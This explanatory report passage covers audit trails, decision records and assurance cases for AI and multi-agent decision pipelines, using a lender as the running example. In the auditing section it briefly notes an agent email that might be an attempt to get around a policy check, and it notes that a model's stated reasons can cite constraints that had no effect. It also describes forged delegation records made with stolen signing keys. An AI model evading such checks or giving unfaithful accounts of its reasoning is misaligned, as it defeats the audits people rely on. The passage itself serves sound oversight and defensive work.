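Solozobov also rated four kinds of system on how much of the six-part record they already produce. In the table below, "yes" means that the system produces the evidence by design, and "partly" means that someone must add logging or analysis. "No" means that added logging could not recover the evidence, and "hidden" means that the evidence exists inside the system but nobody can extract it.

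| Part of the record | Fixed rules | Machine learning with human review | Machine learning with rules | Several AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Boundary | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Quality | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hidden |
| Override | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Time | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 |

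Solozobov assigned these ratings by analysis, without measuring any real system, and no second person rated the cells independently. "Partly" counts as zero in the ratios. If it counted as half a point, they would be 0.92, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.17, in the same order.

The "boundary" ratings are questionable because the schema defines "boundary" as the connections between systems, while the reasons given for the ratings concern how clearly one can see where a model or rule separates outcomes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether any of these systems records its connections. Mixed systems are also rated inconsistently. The opaque model lowers their "context" rating to "partly", but the clear rules are enough for a "yes" on "boundary". Applying the stricter approach to both would lower the mixed systems' score from 0.50 to 0.33, though they would still rank second.

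The earlier paper on the schema gave much higher ratings, with nearly every field "full" for mixed systems, because it rated what a company could record if it built the logging. The later paper rated what a company would have without that work. The lender's pipeline mixes models, rules and people, so the lender can use the later paper's table as a list of the logging it needs to build.

### When agents create the sub-decisions

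So far the lender has known its five steps in advance. Suppose it replaces some of them with an AI agent that decides what to check for each application. For one applicant, the agent reads the payslips and stops. For another, it calls a second agent to look up the employer, and the second agent calls a third to translate a foreign tax return. Each run creates its own decision network, which the lender can draw only afterwards.

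Ordinary logs may not be enough to draw it. Suppose a loan officer asks an agent to assess an applicant while a fraud investigator asks the same agent to look into the applicant's employer. The log records that the agent read a bank statement, searched a company register and wrote a note on the file, but not which request led to which action. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that if the logs contain nothing about delegation, at least two different assignments of actions to requests fit them equally well. The proof is short because it assumes that the delegation information is missing. In practice, the software has to attach a request identifier to every action as it happens.

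A session number is a poor substitute for that identifier because one request can lead to several sessions, as when the agent retries a failed step or a second agent starts its own session. Mishra and Sharad therefore keep one graph showing which actions caused others and another showing who delegated authority to whom. An investigator can use the second graph to find everything done on behalf of the loan officer, including work by agents the officer did not know about.

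Even a full list of actions leaves out what each step relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) describes a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and confirms it after the price has changed. The steps ran in the right order, but the confirmation relied on the old price. Zhao labels each dependency as observed in the log, declared by extra logging, or inferred from an assumption such as "each step used everything before it".

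Zhao then tested whether observed dependencies help to predict which runs fail, using six collections of runs in which agents used tools, wrote code or browsed the web. In three collections, the dependencies improved on a simple prediction from run length. Zhao also made counterfeit graphs, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real graphs did not predict failure detectably better than the counterfeits in any collection. A reconstructed network can therefore seem informative when its links are wrong. The test doesn't show that the real links are worthless, because it used only four summary statistics of each graph, two of which were necessarily the same in the counterfeits. An "observed" link also means only that two steps touched the same file or database row, and an agent can open a payslip and ignore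 it.

When one company delegates a task to another, one of them may also make a false claim about the other. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who steals the signing key of the agent that receives a task and can then invent a record that another company's agent requested the work. It recommends simple linked records within one organisation, and signatures from both agents when a task crosses between organisations.

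Solozobov suggests that each agent should also record what it was authorised to do and which constraints it checked. An agent's own account of its reasons is weak evidence, since a language model's explanation can include constraints that had no effect on its output. The software around the agent can more reliably record whether a check ran. But when another company's model does part of the work, the lender may be unable to obtain such records.

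In the assurance case, the lender can make claims about every network the agents are allowed to form, because it can't argue step by step over one that doesn't exist yet. For example, no agent may refuse an application without human review, and every income figure must link back to an uploaded document. Software can enforce some of these rules during the run and check the rest against the trace.

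Reliability is harder to support this way. If 1,000 applications produce 40 differently shaped networks, each shape has only 25 examples on average. A network that fails on 2% of applications has about a 60% chance of handling 25 without a failure. The lender can measure the failure rate across all applications, but that rate may change whenever the agents start to work differently.

### What an auditor must be able to establish

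Checking such rules afterwards depends on what the trace contains. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for an audit of an agent system:

- Action recoverability: the record describes each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the retries, approvals and handovers around the action.
- Policy checkability: an auditor can determine from the record whether the action followed the rules.
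- Responsibility attribution: the record connects the action to every agent, tool and person in the chain that led to it.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the record without leaving signs.

The need to record sub-decisions is easy to overlook. In one example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email, but the log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the revised one. An auditor who sees only the query and the email can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get around the check.

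Under the third condition, the answer can be that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, the answer is always that the record is insufficient. Suppose the lender's rule is that nobody may approve an application with an unresolved fraud flag. If the log shows when the software raised each flag but not when staff resolved it, auditors can't tell whether an approval that followed a flag broke the rule. Logging more applications in the same format would not help. The lender should therefore write its claims first and derive the log's fields from them.

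Better records need not make a system slow. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a tool that some of them developed. Aegis intercepts each action before an agent carries it out, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action over 1,000 actions. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, but it recorded only who carried out an action and in what session, not the full chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit that meets all five conditions, and they give no guidance on how complete a record has to be.

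One method recovers some information when logs are missing by hiding a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In the main tests, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. With every agent's identity removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%. Such signals can't restore a missing approval or threshold, so they are at best a fallback.

### Decision records compared with ordinary logs

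In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) built software that evaluates several ways to carry out a request, removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and records the choice. In a small experiment, Chernov compared these records with the ordinary log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. The policies and test cases came from a public library for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers.

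| Question for the auditor | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the choice again from the record? | Yes | No |

The decision record contained answers to all six questions, and the log contained answers to two. Chernov chose the questions, and several of them concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. The result therefore illustrates what a log of single verdicts leaves out more than it measures how much better the new records are. The missing information could matter a great deal in lending, where a log entry of "refused £8,000" doesn't show whether the lender considered offering £5,000.

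Chernov could also reproduce the system's choice from the record in all ten decisions tested, by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check and comparing it with the option the system had chosen. This test detects choices that do not follow the system's ranking, but it does not check whether the recorded policy results and scores are correct. It would still have succeeded if the software had wrongly rejected a good option.

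The prototype's records were also less complete than the design called for. They omitted the circumstances of the decision and included policy versions only in the text of error messages, so someone investigating the 0.72 fraud score would lack both.

Testing on policies that other people had written exposed faults in the design. The original rule language could express only 3 of the 49 policies in the library, and an extended version could express 28. The software's verdict matched the library's expected verdict in all 42 cases that it could encode and run. A lender that wants software to check its traces should first find out how many of its own rules the software can express.

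### Updating the argument automatically

After the pipeline records what it did, someone still has to decide which claims the records affect. Xiaofei Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes automating this with the Composable Assurance Framework, which stores each claim as a machine-readable assertion with six parts: an identifier for the property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. For the lender's document reader, the metric might be the share of incomes that match the payslip, the value 0.988, and the context printed monthly payslips. The evidence includes a hash of the model file, so nobody can attach the result to a different version by mistake.

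Three kinds of rule connect the assertions:

- Propagation rules change a claim when a process changes the thing it describes. If a dataset contains no personal information, for instance, a model trained on it does not simply inherit that claim. It gets a new one about how well it resists revealing its training data, which needs a new test.
- Aggregation rules combine claims about parallel components. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
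- Dependency rules make one claim conditional on others. A performance score counts only if the training run finished properly.

The framework's worked example is a chatbot that looks up documents to answer questions. Its library has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the company adds 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule gives the new library

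(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

Before each release, software compares the assertions with a safety policy and blocks the release if any assertion doesn't meet it. Monitoring continues afterwards. In the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have started asking about topics that the library covers poorly. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the engineers get an alert. The rate also exceeds 4%, the threshold at which the software automatically restores the previous version, so it does so. Zhao presents the example as a proof of concept, with numbers that illustrate the method but don't measure its benefits.

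### Where the rules fail

The average accuracy of the documents in the library is 0.92, but users don't ask about documents at random. If 60% of questions lead to the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents users rely on is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86. An answer may also need several documents. If it needs three, each accurate with probability 0.92 and independent of the others, all three are accurate only 78% of the time. Even when the documents are accurate, the chatbot may retrieve the wrong ones or misstate what they contain, so the accuracy of its answers has to be tested directly.

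A majority vote among models can be less accurate than its worst member, so the lowest individual score isn't a safe estimate for the group. Suppose three models are each right on 6 out of 10 cases. All three are right on the same 4 cases, and exactly one is right on each of the other 6. The majority is then right only 40% of the time, although the lowest individual score is 60%. If the models' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 65% of the time. A safe estimate depends on how often the models fail on the same cases, which the individual assertions don't record.

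Under Zhao's dependency rule for truthfulness, the claim that the system is truthful is valid only if someone has verified the accuracy of the data and the quality of the search. The release policy treats these two checks as sufficient as well as necessary, because it accepts the claim once the software has verified both. But a chatbot with accurate documents and a good search can still invent an answer, so an assurance case would also need a side-claim that the chatbot's answers stay faithful to the documents.

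To save time, the framework rechecks only the claims that depend on a changed component and takes the others from a cache. This works for changes to files, but the chatbot's error rate rose without any change to its files. The model's hash still matched, so every cached claim would have looked current. The same could happen to the lender's document reader if more self-employed people applied. Each cached claim needs conditions under which it lapses, and the lender needs a way to notice when they occur:

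| Event | Where the lender would see it | Claim to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the document reader | Version numbers in the trace | How often the reader misreads incomes |
| More self-employed applicants | Document types in the trace | The same, and the risk score's accuracy |
| The decision rule settles more easy cases | Referral rate | How often staff refuse creditworthy applicants |
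| Reviewers stop opening payslips | Records of documents opened | Whether human review catches misread incomes |
| A supplier changes the units of a field | Version of the interface contract | Every claim about steps that use the field |

Automatic rollback suits faults introduced by a new version. In Zhao's example, the likely cause was a change in users' questions, which the old version would also receive. The old version may do worse if its library is smaller. The thresholds also make little allowance for sampling error. The monitor checks 1,000 answers, so a measured error rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 3.7% to 6.4%. If the true rate stayed at 2%, about one sample in 50 would reach the 3% limit, causing about seven false alarms a year if samples are taken daily.

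A lender can react quickly to misread incomes, because clerks can check them the same day, but it has to wait for results from its trial of random approvals to get evidence of wrongful refusals. Restoring an old model also does not help people whom the faulty one has already refused. The lender can use the trace to list every application that the faulty version processed, then run those applications through the corrected pipeline and contact the people whose result changes.

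### Collecting fairness evidence continuously

Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, give people a larger role. Their paper, *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, describes a two-stage process. First, a team including developers, legal staff and other stakeholders agrees on the fairness claims and what would count as evidence. Software then collects that evidence from documents developers already keep, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose, test results and limits. For each group, a separate fairness log lists the statistic, its value and the threshold it should meet.

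Zhao's framework calculates new values and can block a release automatically, whereas the Turing Institute's tool keeps the evidence current and leaves the judgement to the team. The Turing Institute's approach is better suited to fairness, because people disagree about which statistic to use. Zhao accepts that some properties are hard to measure, and suggests that for these a release should also require a signed review by an expert.

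Sabuncuoglu and colleagues tried their tool on an example themselves. They examined whether FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral, works equally well on news from richer and poorer parts of the world. Its accuracy was 0.57 on a set of Indian financial news, compared with a published figure of 0.88 on its original test data. Three standard measures of group fairness showed no significant differences. The researchers also replaced the word "Europe" in one misclassified article with the names of other regions. The model's answer stayed the same, so they treated the mistake as a reliability problem.

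The drop from 0.88 to 0.57 deserves more attention than the fairness measures. If the model is less accurate because the news is Indian, that is the unfairness the team was looking for. But the two datasets may differ in difficulty or in how people labelled them, so the comparison can't show whether the region caused the drop. A fair test would use news from several regions, labelled in the same way.

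The walkthrough shows that the tool can gather and store such results. No outside team used it, and the example did not follow a deployed system over time, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone notice unfairness sooner.

In a multi-step decision, the fairness log would also need figures for the whole route from application to outcome. But the more figures a lender watches, the more often one will cross its limit by chance. With 20 independent comparisons a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender would get at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks. The lender should decide beforehand which alarms stop the pipeline and which only prompt a larger sample.
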